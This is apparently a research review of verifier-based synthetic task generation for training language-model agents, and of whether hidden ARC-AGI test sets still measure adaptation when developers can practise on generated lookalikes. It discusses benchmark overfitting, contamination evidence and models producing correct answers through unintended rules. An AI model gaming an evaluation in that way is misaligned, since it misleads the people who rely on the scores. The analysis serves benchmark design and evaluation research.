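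RLVE, the set of 400 hand-built environments by Zeng and colleagues, adjusts these settings automatically. Once the model reliably solves problems at one level, the environment introduces harder ones. This keeps solve rates in the useful range without training a second model to propose problems.

Zeng and colleagues tested the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been through long reinforcement learning. Training on all 400 environments added an average of 3.37 points on six outside reasoning benchmarks. Continuing the model's original training added 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing. So training on artificial puzzles carries over to other reasoning problems, and new kinds of task can improve a model after more training on the old ones has nearly stopped helping.

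### Computer and tool use

Desktop applications rarely come with tests that show whether a user's request was carried out correctly, so Wei, Ma and colleagues built the verifiers first in *OpenComputer*. For each of 33 applications, a coding agent wrote a program that reads the application's state directly, such as the cells of a spreadsheet or the bookmarks in a browser.

They then had an agent carry out simple tasks and compared the verifier's verdicts with a language model's to find faults in the verifier. The two disagreed on 159 of 450 tasks, and the verifier was at fault in 76 of these. An automatic repair process fixed 68 of the 76. Agreement with human reviewers on a separate set of tasks rose from 85.2% to 94.1%.

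Next, a language model proposes tasks that a real user might want done, without seeing what the verifiers can check. If it started from the available checks, it would tend to write only tasks that are easy to check. The system then deals with each realistic and sufficiently difficult proposal in one of three ways:

- If the verifier can already check the result, the task stays.
- If the application stores the necessary information but the verifier doesn't read it yet, the coding agent extends the verifier.
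- If success depends on how something looks, such as whether an arrow in a diagram joins the right boxes, the task stays out of the benchmark.

Seventeen tasks fell into the last group, and the finished set has 1,000.

To keep the tasks varied and avoid what Wei, Ma and colleagues call "coverage collapse", the process periodically reviews each application's features for missing or repetitive kinds of work and requests new tasks to fill the gaps, with priority for gaps that a verifier can check reliably. The new tasks therefore mainly cover work that can be checked, and the 17 excluded tasks may understate how much work cannot be. Wei, Ma and colleagues used the tasks to test existing models rather than to train one, so OpenComputer shows how to build the first half of the loop but not how much a model would gain from training on the tasks.

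In *ToolSpace*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) work in the opposite direction, starting with actions known to succeed and deriving a task from them. They collected over 200,000 records of agents using tools such as email, spreadsheets and databases. They linked two consecutive tool calls if the second used the first one's output, acted on the same object, or succeeded after the first had failed. The resulting network has 2,042 tools in 804 environments.

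A program then follows a random path through this network, executing each call and backing up when one fails. For example, a path might involve finding an invoice in an email, entering the amount in a spreadsheet and messaging a colleague. A language model turns the finished path into a request that doesn't name the tools or their order, and writes checks for the result. The task stays only if replaying the path from the start passes every check.

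Every ToolSpace task therefore has a known solution before any model attempts it, whereas OpenComputer has to establish one afterwards. But ToolSpace can only combine steps that earlier agents have taken. Still, replacing the recorded links with ones that a language model considered plausible lowered the trained model's score on AutomationBench, a test of office workflows, from 45.8 to 37.8.

The open model Kimi K3 generated 34,376 successful traces. Training Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on them raised its average score on seven outside benchmarks from 23.0 to 41.0, and reinforcement learning on 653 further tasks raised it to 43.2. Dong and colleagues do not give a total cost, but they estimate that their method would need 55% fewer generated files than an earlier one because it builds databases only for environments whose tools change something.

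### Near and distant benchmarks

If the loop mainly increases coverage, its gains should be largest on benchmarks that resemble the generated tasks, but if it teaches general skills, the gains should extend to less similar benchmarks too. Two other projects each tested their models on a benchmark from their own pipeline and on outside ones, which allows a fairly direct comparison.

*SKT* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to use "skills", packages of instructions and scripts for particular jobs. It generated 4,000 tasks and 27,164 successful traces, and used the same pipeline to make a separate test, SkillEval. *AgentOmnia* (Huawei Cloud's post-training team, 2026) generated 52,361 tasks in 5,018 simulated environments and tested the trained model on a companion benchmark, OmniaBench.

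| Training | Nearer benchmark | Gain in points | More distant benchmark | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SKT | SkillEval | 14.6 | Average of three outside benchmarks | 8.1 |
| AgentOmnia | OmniaBench, harder subset | 28.0 | Average of three outside benchmarks | about 15.8 |
| ToolSpace, 35B model | AutomationBench | 37.6 | OfficeQA Pro, questions about documents | 3.0 |
| SWE-growth | SWE-bench Pro | 4.0 | TerminalBench 2.1, command-line tasks | 6.2 |

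The SKT figures are averages over two models and two harnesses. AgentOmnia's figure for outside benchmarks is calculated from its published four-benchmark average, assuming that average includes the harder subset of OmniaBench.

In the first three rows, the gain on the benchmark closer to the training tasks is at least 1.7 times the gain on the more distant one. Points on different benchmarks aren't strictly comparable, since some leave more room for improvement than others, but the pattern suggests that much of the improvement comes from training on tasks similar to the benchmark's, though the gains on the more distant benchmarks are still substantial.

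Some of these gains may reflect better working habits rather than knowledge of the subject. One of SKT's outside benchmarks asks which of two molecules binds more strongly to a protein. The models scored 32% to 34% before training and 42% to 47% afterwards, all below the 50% expected from guessing. Most likely, the trained models finished the task and gave a usable answer more often.

SWE-growth is the exception, since it improved more on command-line tasks, which it never generated, than on software issues. Nearly half of that distant gain was already present after an initial stage of training on traces from Kimi K3. Liang and colleagues also varied the number of source issues:

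| Source issues | SWE-bench Pro | TerminalBench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 101 | 32.0% | 17.5% |
| 400 | 32.6% | 17.7% |
| 1,000 | 33.3% | 16.1% |

The score on the benchmark closer to the training tasks kept rising slowly, while the TerminalBench score stopped improving. TerminalBench scores vary by about two points between runs, so the drop in the last figure reflects a plateau rather than a decline. The model seems to have learned most of what transfers to other tasks from a small amount of generated practice, and further practice mainly improved its coverage of software repair.

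Very narrow training has a clearer effect on the tasks it targets. Yang and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model on 700 more traces from a single project, and its score on that project's later issues rose from 33.3% to 42.4%, with only a small loss elsewhere. The test had 22 issues, so the gain is about two issues.

Specialised training can also damage unrelated skills. The Lean prover that Bailey and colleagues started from had become so poor at following instructions that it used the required format only 55% of the time when they asked it to grade problems.

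Dong and colleagues tested whether ToolSpace owed its gains to environments that resembled the benchmarks. They trained one model on the half of the environments most similar to the benchmarks and another on a random half. The two models' scores differed by at most 1.7 points on four benchmarks. This is only limited evidence of general skill, because a random half would be expected to include about half of the most similar environments. Removing all of those would be a stricter test.

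### Where the loop stalls

The loop needs a verifier that takes little compute and has a specific result to check for. Planted bugs suit it because the solver learns from a report or test code what the software should do. *SWE-sweep* (2026) gives agents 100 repositories containing 4,068 real bugs in total, with no information about what is wrong. The best of seven models fixed 4.7% of the bugs, and the main difficulty was finding them rather than repairing them. A developer could plant bugs and reward a model for finding them, but the verifier would recognise only the planted ones, so the model would get no credit for finding a real, unknown bug.

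Slow environments also limit the loop. On a set of OpenComputer tasks, GPT-5.4 took an average of 288 seconds per task through the graphical interface. At that speed, eight attempts at each of a million tasks would take 640,000 machine-hours for one round. In a separate comparison on the same tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 took 622 seconds through the graphical interface and 141 seconds with command-line tools, but its success rate was lower with the command-line tools (67.2%, compared with 73.0%).

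Missing knowledge is harder to fix with more attempts. Wei, Sun and colleagues argue that a person who had only a Python interpreter to learn from, as a system like Absolute Zero does, could master every detail of the language but would never discover what real software projects contain. Their own method brings in outside knowledge through the repositories.

ToolSpace's results on Harvey LAB, a benchmark of legal work, fit this account. Training on ToolSpace traces raised a 744-billion-parameter model's score from 13.3 to 27.5, but the 35-billion-parameter model's score only from 0.8 to 1.7. An 8-billion-parameter model stayed at zero. Practice in combining tools probably helps only a model that already has enough legal knowledge, although larger models have other advantages too.

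### How much investment decides

A set of 50,000 tasks cost \$1,360. At that price, models might master any domain with a workable verifier once someone pays for enough tasks and environments. ToolSpace offers some support for this. Its trained model scored 9.2 on AutomationBench with a sixteenth of the environments, 33.8 with an eighth, and 45.8 with all of them.

But training on more tasks does not reliably improve a model's skill. In SWE-growth, using ten times as many source issues raised the score on SWE-bench Pro by 1.3 points and did not raise it on TerminalBench. A model trained on SWE-smith's much larger collection was slightly weaker than one trained on SWE-Gym's real issues. The ToolSpace data that greatly improved performance on office workflows barely changed the smaller models' scores on legal work.

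Models also improve in domains for which no one generated training tasks. RLVE's puzzles raised scores on external reasoning benchmarks, and SWE-growth improved performance on command-line work without generating any command-line tasks. Investment largely determines which domains have generated tasks and verifiers, but a model's performance in a domain also depends on its existing knowledge, the realism of the tasks and transfer from other domains.

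## Why hidden test tasks may no longer measure adaptation

The best models now solve nearly all of the hidden tasks in ARC's first two versions. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the model scored 97.5% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on that of ARC-AGI-2. The model is unlikely to have memorised the answers, because ARC Prize doesn't publish these tasks. But a model could reach such scores either by working out unfamiliar rules during the test or by practising beforehand on so many similar tasks that few of the rules were unfamiliar.

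### What hiding the tasks prevents

A model that has trained on the test tasks themselves can reproduce the answers without being able to solve anything new. Hidden tasks rule this out. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that they don't rule out a "higher-level" shortcut, which works as follows:

1. The public and hidden tasks come from nearly the same distribution.
2. A developer can therefore imitate the hidden tasks by imitating the public ones.
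3. Reasoning models can solve tasks some distance from their training data, so the imitations only have to come close.
4. With enough imitations, most hidden tasks lie near a training task, and the model can solve them with little or no adaptation.
5. The score is then high whether or not the model adapts well to rules unlike those it has practised.

The first step holds for ARC-AGI-2, whose designers deliberately matched the sets. The fourth step is the uncertain one, because nobody has measured coverage on the real benchmark. Making every task different from the others doesn't block the shortcut, because reviewers can compare a new task with existing ones but not with the million that a developer might generate later.

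Some arithmetic shows how coverage can hide differences in the ability to adapt. Let $C$ be the coverage, $a$ the model's accuracy on covered tasks and $u$ its accuracy on the rest. Its expected score is

$$Ca + (1 - C)u$$

Suppose that two models both get 95% of covered tasks right. On uncovered tasks, one gets 10% right and the other 80%.

| Coverage | Score of the weak adapter | Score of the strong adapter | Difference in points |
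|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 80.0% | 70.0 |
| 50% | 52.5% | 87.5% | 35.0 |
| 90% | 86.5% | 93.5% | 7.0 |
| 98% | 93.3% | 94.7% | 1.4 |

On a set of 120 tasks, a difference of 1.4 points is less than two tasks, so the test could easily rank the two models in the wrong order.

The hidden set still gives a reliable estimate of how well a model solves tasks of this kind, including ones it has never seen. But this estimate measures skill, and Chollet objected to such measures in 2019 because a developer can raise a model's skill by training it on more data. He wanted a benchmark that machines could not master through enormous amounts of practice, as they had when they beat the best players at games such as Go.

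Two systems could both score 85% on the hidden tasks, one after training on the 1,000 public tasks and the other on a million generated ones. Chollet's measure would rate the second system far lower despite the equal scores. ARC Prize publishes a cost per task next to each score, but that cost covers only the work done during the test.

### The colours in Gemini's reasoning

The Foundation's evidence that this has happened comes from its test of Gemini 3 Deep Think. The Foundation's prompt presented ARC grids as arrays of integers and mentioned neither ARC nor colours. Yet the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." In ARC's standard colour code, 3 is green and 6 is magenta.

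The model almost certainly did not guess these colours. Picking two different colours at random from ARC's ten would give it a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right. ARC's colour code also differs from the best-known numbering of colours in computing, the one for text terminals, in which 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan. So the model had learned the code from ARC material, and it recognised the format from the arrays alone.

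But the model could have learned the colour code from the web. The tasks have been public since 2019, and many papers, programs and discussions repeat the colours. A model would call 3 green whether it had only read those pages or had trained on a million generated tasks, so the excerpt doesn't show which happened. It also doesn't show how many points the familiarity added, since knowing a colour's name helps little in finding a rule.

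ARC Prize first published the excerpt in December 2025 to support the narrower claim about exposure to public data, and it could not say how much this exposure helped. It later added generated tasks to the explanation but cited the same excerpt for the larger claim.

### What developers say they trained on

Developers' own statements are more direct evidence, although they are short. The scores below are semi-private ones.

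| Model | Training on ARC, according to its developer | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 preview, December 2024 | Public ARC-AGI-1 tasks | 76% to 88% | Not yet released |
| o3, April 2025 | No direct training | 41% to 53% | Below 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Public ARC-AGI-1 tasks | 80.0% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Public ARC-AGI-1 tasks | 94.0% | 69.2% |

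The two accounts of the o3 preview differ slightly on its training data. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* describes the data as coming from the public training set, while ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) describes it as 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset. If OpenAI used 75% of the training set, the model was trained on 300 tasks, which is far too few for a dense sample.

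The fall from 76% to 53% doesn't show how much those tasks helped, because the released o3 was a different model, which OpenAI had tuned for chat and ran with less computing power. The preview cost an estimated \$200 per task when it scored 76%, whereas the released o3 at medium effort cost about \$2.50 per task even on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The difference in computing power alone might explain the lower score, and ARC Prize had no way to test the same model with and without the ARC data.

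The first version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 stated that the company had trained the model only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, and it reported the model's scores on the public test set. A later correction said that Anthropic had mixed the two sets and trained on a new split of them, so the public scores were not a fair test. Anthropic replaced them with scores on the semi-private set, whose hidden tasks avoid this kind of problem.

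Anthropic similarly says that it trained Claude Opus 4.6 on the public ARC-AGI-1 data and did no training specifically for ARC-AGI-2. Yet Opus 4.6 scored 31.6 points higher than its predecessor on ARC-AGI-2. If both models trained on the same public tasks, those tasks can't explain the rise. Opus 4.6 had a larger reasoning budget, 120,000 tokens instead of 64,000, and was probably a better reasoner in general. But neither statement mentions generated tasks, and any practice on ARC-AGI-1 is also practice in the format of ARC-AGI-2.

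### Public and hidden scores

A model that had memorised public tasks should do better on them than on hidden ones. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) reports that the o3 preview scored 82.8% on 400 public tasks with less compute and 91.5% with more. On the 100 semi-private tasks, it scored 75.7% and 87.5%. The gaps of 7.1 and 4.0 points could be due to chance in a set of 100 tasks, or the public tasks could be easier.

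Other models may show larger gaps. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the company Poetiq found many language models did significantly worse on semi-private tasks than on public ones. Poetiq expected its own system to also lose points on the semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, but thought the public and semi-private sets of ARC-AGI-2 were better matched.

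However, a small gap between the public and hidden scores is not evidence against the Foundation's claim. Memorising the public tasks raises only the public score, but practising on a dense sample of the task space raises both. Comparing the scores can therefore reveal memorisation, but it can't distinguish dense coverage from good adaptation. Changing the tasks is a better way to look for that difference.

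### Replacing the digits with symbols

The digits in an ARC grid are arbitrary labels, so a solver that has understood a task should be able to solve it with any other symbols. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested this with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They replaced 0 with an exclamation mark, 1 with a question mark, 2 with an ampersand and so on, without changing the rules or the prompt. They ran the model twice on each public evaluation set.

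| | Digits | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2% and 80.8% | 63.2% and 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5% and 23.5% | 16.8% and 13.5% |

The model's score fell on average by about a sixth on ARC-AGI-1 and a third on ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC tasks had overfitted the model to the usual digits. This drop is stronger evidence than the colours in Gemini's reasoning because it shows an effect on the score.

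The cause is less certain. Training text includes grids of digits from spreadsheets, programs and scientific data, but few grids of punctuation marks, so a model with no ARC training might do worse with symbols too. The software that splits text into tokens may also handle digits and symbols differently. Beger and colleagues call the experiment preliminary, and it covers only one model. Repeating it with a model known to have had little exposure to ARC would help separate these explanations.

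A model that scores lower when a test changes format has not necessarily failed to adapt. Most of the same paper's experiments use ConceptARC, a set of 480 ARC-like tasks, each built around one simple concept such as "inside and outside". With text input, o3 got 77.1% of them right. With pictures, it got only 5.6%, or 29.2% when it could also run Python programs. With pictures and Python, however, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the tasks, so on many tasks it had evidently understood the rule but failed to produce the correct grid.

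Changing the symbols could also fail to reveal most of the benefit of dense practice. A model that has learned "draw a line down from each coloured cell" from thousands of examples might recognise that rule in any notation. The loss of a sixth therefore does not show how much practice contributed to the score. Researchers would have to change the rules as well to measure that.

### Right answers from unintended rules

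On ConceptARC, Beger and colleagues asked models and people to write a rule with each grid, then judged whether the rule captured the intended idea. About 27% of the correct grids from o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came with a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples in an unintended way. The figure was about 19% for Claude Sonnet 4 and about 7% for people.

In one of these tasks, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude's rule was to find the numbers that occur least often, sort them and take the second smallest. This gave the right answer only because of the arbitrary numbers that stand for the colours. A person who sees the colours could not make this mistake, so the comparison with people is a little unfair. The researchers also couldn't classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct answers.

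The released o3 produced many of these unintended rules, and OpenAI says it did not train that model directly on ARC, so the rules aren't a sign of practice on ARC. However, they make a correct grid weaker evidence that a model found the abstraction the designers had in mind.

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested whether models can use a rule in several ways once they have inferred it. They took the 400 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-1 and gave the model five jobs for each:

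- write a program that carries out the rule
- judge whether each of five grid pairs follows it
- make up a new pair
- repair a faulty pair
- work backwards from an output to a possible input

Five recent models produced the correct output grid for 63% to 89% of the tasks, but did all five jobs correctly for only 21% to 58%. The models also ranked differently on the two measures. MiniMax M2.5 produced more correct output grids than Kimi K2.5 (72.9% vs. 63.4%), but did all five jobs correctly on fewer tasks (20.6% vs. 38.6%). Models with similar ARC scores can evidently differ a great deal in how well they handle the rules.

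Much of the drop comes from requiring five successes in a row. A model that does each job correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, would do all five correctly only 44% of the time. Beger and colleagues checked this with 20 tasks on which GPT-5.4 had already passed everything. It failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given the five different jobs again, and in 20.2% when given one job five times. Most of the failures on these tasks therefore look like ordinary unreliability, and a smaller part comes from having to use the rule in a new way.

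Beger and colleagues also wrote 50 new tasks, on which no model did all five jobs correctly more than 8% of the time. The new tasks are probably harder, so the low scores don't necessarily show that models fail on unfamiliar rules. The team rates their difficulty as between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, and only two or three team members tried each one.

### Better reasoning in general

Better reasoning could also explain high scores without dense coverage. The Foundation partly accepts this explanation, since it credits reasoning models with a real ability to adapt. The results above also support it. Claude Opus 4.6 improved greatly on ARC-AGI-2 without any reported change in its ARC training, and GPT-5.2 kept about five sixths of its ARC-AGI-1 score when the digits were removed. Models also improved at mathematics and programming over the same period, but developers had trained them heavily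 on checkable tasks in those fields too.

However, the gains in reasoning did not at first carry over to the new format of ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. We would expect them to carry over if reasoning had improved equally for every kind of problem. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. One common failure was to mistake a game for a different one from the training data.

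Scores on the games and the grid puzzles are hard to compare because only the games require exploration and planning. A model could be very good at inferring rules from examples and still play badly. Claude Opus 5 later reached 30.2% on the games. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed it after the format had become public, which makes targeted practice possible but doesn't show that any took place. Either better reasoning or more practice could produce such a rise, and both may well have contributed.

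### Practice as a legitimate way to learn

Another reply to the Foundation is that practice isn't cheating. Chollet and colleagues say the public training tasks are meant to demonstrate the format and let a solver learn the core knowledge that the tasks assume. No rule limits developers to 1,000 tasks. A customer who wants a certain kind of problem solved also has no reason to care whether the model learned to solve it before the test or during it.

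Some practice with the format may even make the test fairer. People see coloured pictures, while a language model usually receives nested lists of numbers. *Beating ARC the hard way* (2024) argues that most people could not solve the tasks in that form. They would have to recognise the data format, notice that the numbers form grids and print them out before looking for a rule. A model that has learned to read the lists has only gained the ability to perceive the grids, which people already have through eyesight.

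However, the Foundation's argument is about learning most of the rules in advance, which is different from learning to read the lists. The argument also doesn't depend on anyone having cheated. A score earned fairly can still be a poor guide to how the model would handle a kind of task that nobody had prepared it for.

### The experience that people bring

Adults also come to ARC with decades of experience looking at objects, sorting things and solving puzzles. It may seem one-sided to count a model's training against it and ignore that experience.

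People's advantage is mostly general, though. Chollet and colleagues report that every ARC-AGI-2 task was solved by at least two members of the public with no prior training. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people take an average of about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 task and 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 task. At those speeds, a person working 2,000 hours a year would need about four years to practise on a million ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and about 42 years for a million ARC-AGI-2 tasks.

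People are not especially accurate on ARC tasks. For the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1, Vahdati and colleagues put the average person's score at 77%, while the ConceptARC paper by Beger and colleagues gives 64% and cites the same human study. The best models score well above both figures. The argument that people are better at these tasks now depends on how little specific practice they need, but there is no comparable figure for the models. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed which public ARC tasks they used for some of their models, but those disclosures don't cover whether they also trained on generated tasks, or how many.

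## How benchmarks have been redesigned in response

If practice on imitations can raise a score on hidden tasks, the hidden tasks should not resemble anything developers can imitate. The ARC Prize Foundation drew this conclusion in *ARC-AGI-3*, which advises benchmark designers to make private sets out-of-distribution, that is, to produce them by a different process from the public examples. The benchmark the Foundation released in March 2026 follows this advice and also replaces the grid puzzles with games.

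### Games without instructions

A player of ARC-AGI-3 sees a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours and takes one action at a time. Depending on the game, an action can be pressing one of up to five keys, undoing a move or clicking on a cell. Nothing changes between turns, so quick reflexes don't help. The player isn't told what the keys do, what the shapes represent or how to win. In the official prompt, a model is told only that it is playing a game, that it should win and how to reply.

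Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial that even random moves sometimes complete, and later levels combine what the player has learned so far. As in the earlier versions, the games require only core knowledge. The designers left out numbers, letters and conventions such as green for "go".

The demonstrations in a grid puzzle contain all the evidence about the rule, whereas the player of a game has to produce the evidence, for example by pressing a key to see what moves. Some adaptation is therefore unavoidable, because even a model that had practised on a very similar game would have to find out which game it was playing. But practice could make that much quicker, so the benchmark counts actions.

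A studio at the Foundation wrote the games by hand. Automated players made up to a million random moves to find levels that could be won by luck. Ten members of the public then tried each game, and it qualified only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they saw it. The Foundation's claim that people can solve 100% of the games refers to this standard.

### Scoring actions against people

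The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency. For each level, the Foundation ranks the people who finished it by how many actions they took, and uses the middle one as the baseline (the third of five, for example). If the baseline is $h$ actions and the model takes $a$, the level score is

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An unfinished level scores zero. Because the ratio of the human baseline to the model's action count is squared, a model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. To save money, the Foundation stops a model at five times the baseline, when the level is worth 4%.

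The game score is a weighted average in which level 1 has weight 1, level 2 has weight 2, and so on. Here is an invented game with five levels:

| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Model's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 25 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | Not finished | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 5.59 and the weights to 15, so the model scores 37% on this game. The game score is also capped at the weighted share of levels completed, here 10/15, or 67%, so that a model can't make up for unfinished levels by being very efficient on the others. The benchmark score is the average of all the game scores.

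A score of 100% therefore means efficient play on every level, which is more than most people manage. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the official game logs that the average human tester scored 48%.

### Keeping the hidden games different

Most ARC-AGI-2 tasks are public, but most ARC-AGI-3 games are hidden. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 private ones. The public games are meant to demonstrate the format, and the hidden games use a wider range of mechanics that overlap little with those in the public games. A developer who imitated only the public games would therefore miss many of the mechanics in the hidden ones.

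The hidden games are also harder than the public ones, for people as well as models, so comparing scores on the two sets is less informative. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from summer 2026, scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones. The difference could come from unfamiliar mechanics, greater difficulty or both. Measuring against human action counts only partly corrects for the difference in difficulty.

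The designers also wanted every game to differ from the others. As a practical test, they considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions joined together.

This test is lenient. It catches near-copies, but two games can share most of their logic and still pass. Suppose each game takes 500 lines of code to solve, and the two solutions share 400 of those lines. One program of 600 lines can then solve both games. It is only 40% shorter than the 1,000 lines of the separate solutions, so the pair passes. The pair would fail only if the joint program shrank to 500 lines, the length of a single solution.

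### Rules against preparation

*ARC-AGI-3* distinguishes two kinds of overfitting, one of which is task-specific overfitting, where developers prepare a system for the same games it is then tested on. Because developers can do this with the public games, the ARC Prize Foundation keeps scores on those games off its official leaderboard. It also released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves.

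In *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (Bedi, 2026), an agent running on GPT-5.6 completed all 25 public games and wrote manuals for them. Gemini 3.7 Flash then read the manuals and scored 96.42. That score is weak evidence of how well Gemini learns an unfamiliar game by playing it.

Domain-specific overfitting is preparation for ARC-AGI-3 games in general. One form is training on many similar generated games, which would include applying the verifier-based loop to this benchmark. The other is building advice about such games into the harness, the software around a model that gives it observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions. For example, the harness in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) includes the advice that the games are deterministic and that later levels usually extend earlier mechanics. A person tested at the Foundation's centre would have to work that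 out.

The Foundation had evidence that specialised harnesses don't transfer well. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tested the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers hadn't seen. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. According to ARC Prize, an entrant who won third prize at the June milestone of the 2026 competition also found that results on public games poorly predicted results on the hidden leaderboard.

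The official leaderboard therefore gives every model the same short prompt, with no added strategies or tools. This keeps advice about the games out of the harness, but it can't prevent developers from training their models on similar games. The Foundation can ban such training, but to enforce the ban it would need information that only the developers have.

### How long the benchmark held

At launch, the best of four leading models scored 0.50% on the semi-private games. Six months later, models had made substantial progress toward solving the benchmark. The table shows scores under the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model saves. The December figures come from Faisal.

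| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| By August | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% |

Some of these models scored far higher when the harness preserved more of their earlier work. With this version of the harness, which the Foundation calls the provider adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, GPT-6.2 Astra 100% and Gemini 4 Argon 97.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

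TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which news reports often compare, came from different harnesses, and that the fair comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%. That is still an eightfold rise in less than two months.

### What the harness contributes

OpenAI had investigated Sol's low score in July and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. Sol could see its past moves and short notes about them, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again on each turn. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

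OpenAI changed two settings so that Sol kept its private reasoning from turn to turn and a long history was summarised instead of cut off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while its output fell to a sixth of what it had been. The model's weights did not change, and the new settings contained no advice about the games.

The Foundation's provider adapter works in a similar way. ARC Prize's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that much of the difficulty came from lost memory. Under the standard harness, Astra scored 38.6% at medium reasoning effort and 62.7% at maximum effort. With the adapter, it scored between 98.4% and 99.9% at every level from medium upwards. TNW reports that Astra used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter on games it solved under both setups at the same effort level. Under the standard harness, Astra probably used much of the extra reasoning to reconstruct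 what it had already worked out.

Other harnesses organise how the model learns a game. Schema has the model write the game's mechanics as a program, check the program's predictions against what happens, and use the program to plan. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together scored 98.98% on the public games this way. This score somewhat overstates their performance, because Fable 5 replayed the games on which Opus had scored below 80 and the better score counted. In *Schema* (2026), Fable 5 completed all 25 public games with 57% as many actions as the human baseline, compared with 14 games completed using an ordinary coding harness.

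The checking matters because a model can keep acting on a wrong idea of the game. In one test without the checking, the model assumed it could reuse certain stations. It carried on for 42 actions after the first sign that this was false, went back to a used station and ran out of energy.

NVIDIA (2026) reports a similar jump for Claude Opus 5, from 30% on its own to 100% within an agent system called AVO. But adding tools doesn't always help, and Tufa Labs, which won the first milestone prize in June, found that its model played worse with hand-designed tools than when it could improvise in Python.

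### Whether generated games explain the rise

A developer could run the loop on games like these. A model can write a game because a game is a program, and the game's code detects when a player has won. The Foundation has published a toolkit for running its games, and its engine was built to produce at least 1,000 frames per second, so simulating the games would take little compute compared with running the model. A developer could also copy the Foundation's quality checks and discard games that a player can win by moving at random.

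Researchers are already training game-playing agents on synthetic material, as in *From Game Generation to Game Playing* and *Player-1*, both from the autumn of 2026. But there is no direct evidence of whether OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trained on generated lookalikes to prepare for ARC-AGI-3.

The harness results explain why the early scores were so low, but not why later models did so much better under the standard harness. The later models may have become better at writing notes for themselves, since notes were all they could carry forward. Better reasoning, more training on long tasks of other kinds, and practice on similar games would also help.

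Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect general ability. *Schema* notes that models whose training data ended before the benchmark's release had already scored up to 30% in the official harness. Their training data could not have included anything about the finished benchmark. But the Foundation had released three preview games in July 2025, and a developer's data cutoff doesn't show which games it generated for training.

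Astra's 37-point gap between harnesses also suggests that OpenAI had not trained it heavily under the exact conditions of the official test. A model with a lot of practice under the standard harness should have learned to take good enough notes. This is weak evidence, because the gap would look the same if OpenAI had trained Astra on generated games with OpenAI's own memory settings.

The competition systems are better documented. Frieder's system, which used an open model, scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. It learned each game by testing ideas with short series of actions and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful scripts in files. Frieder did not train the model's weights on the test games. Tufa Labs won the final competition with 72.56%.

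Scores like these show how much a system can learn during a game without updating its weights, but they don't rule out earlier practice. After six hours, one of Frieder's selected submissions switched to weights trained by reinforcement learning on the agents' recorded work. The makers of the open model may also have trained it on games of their own.

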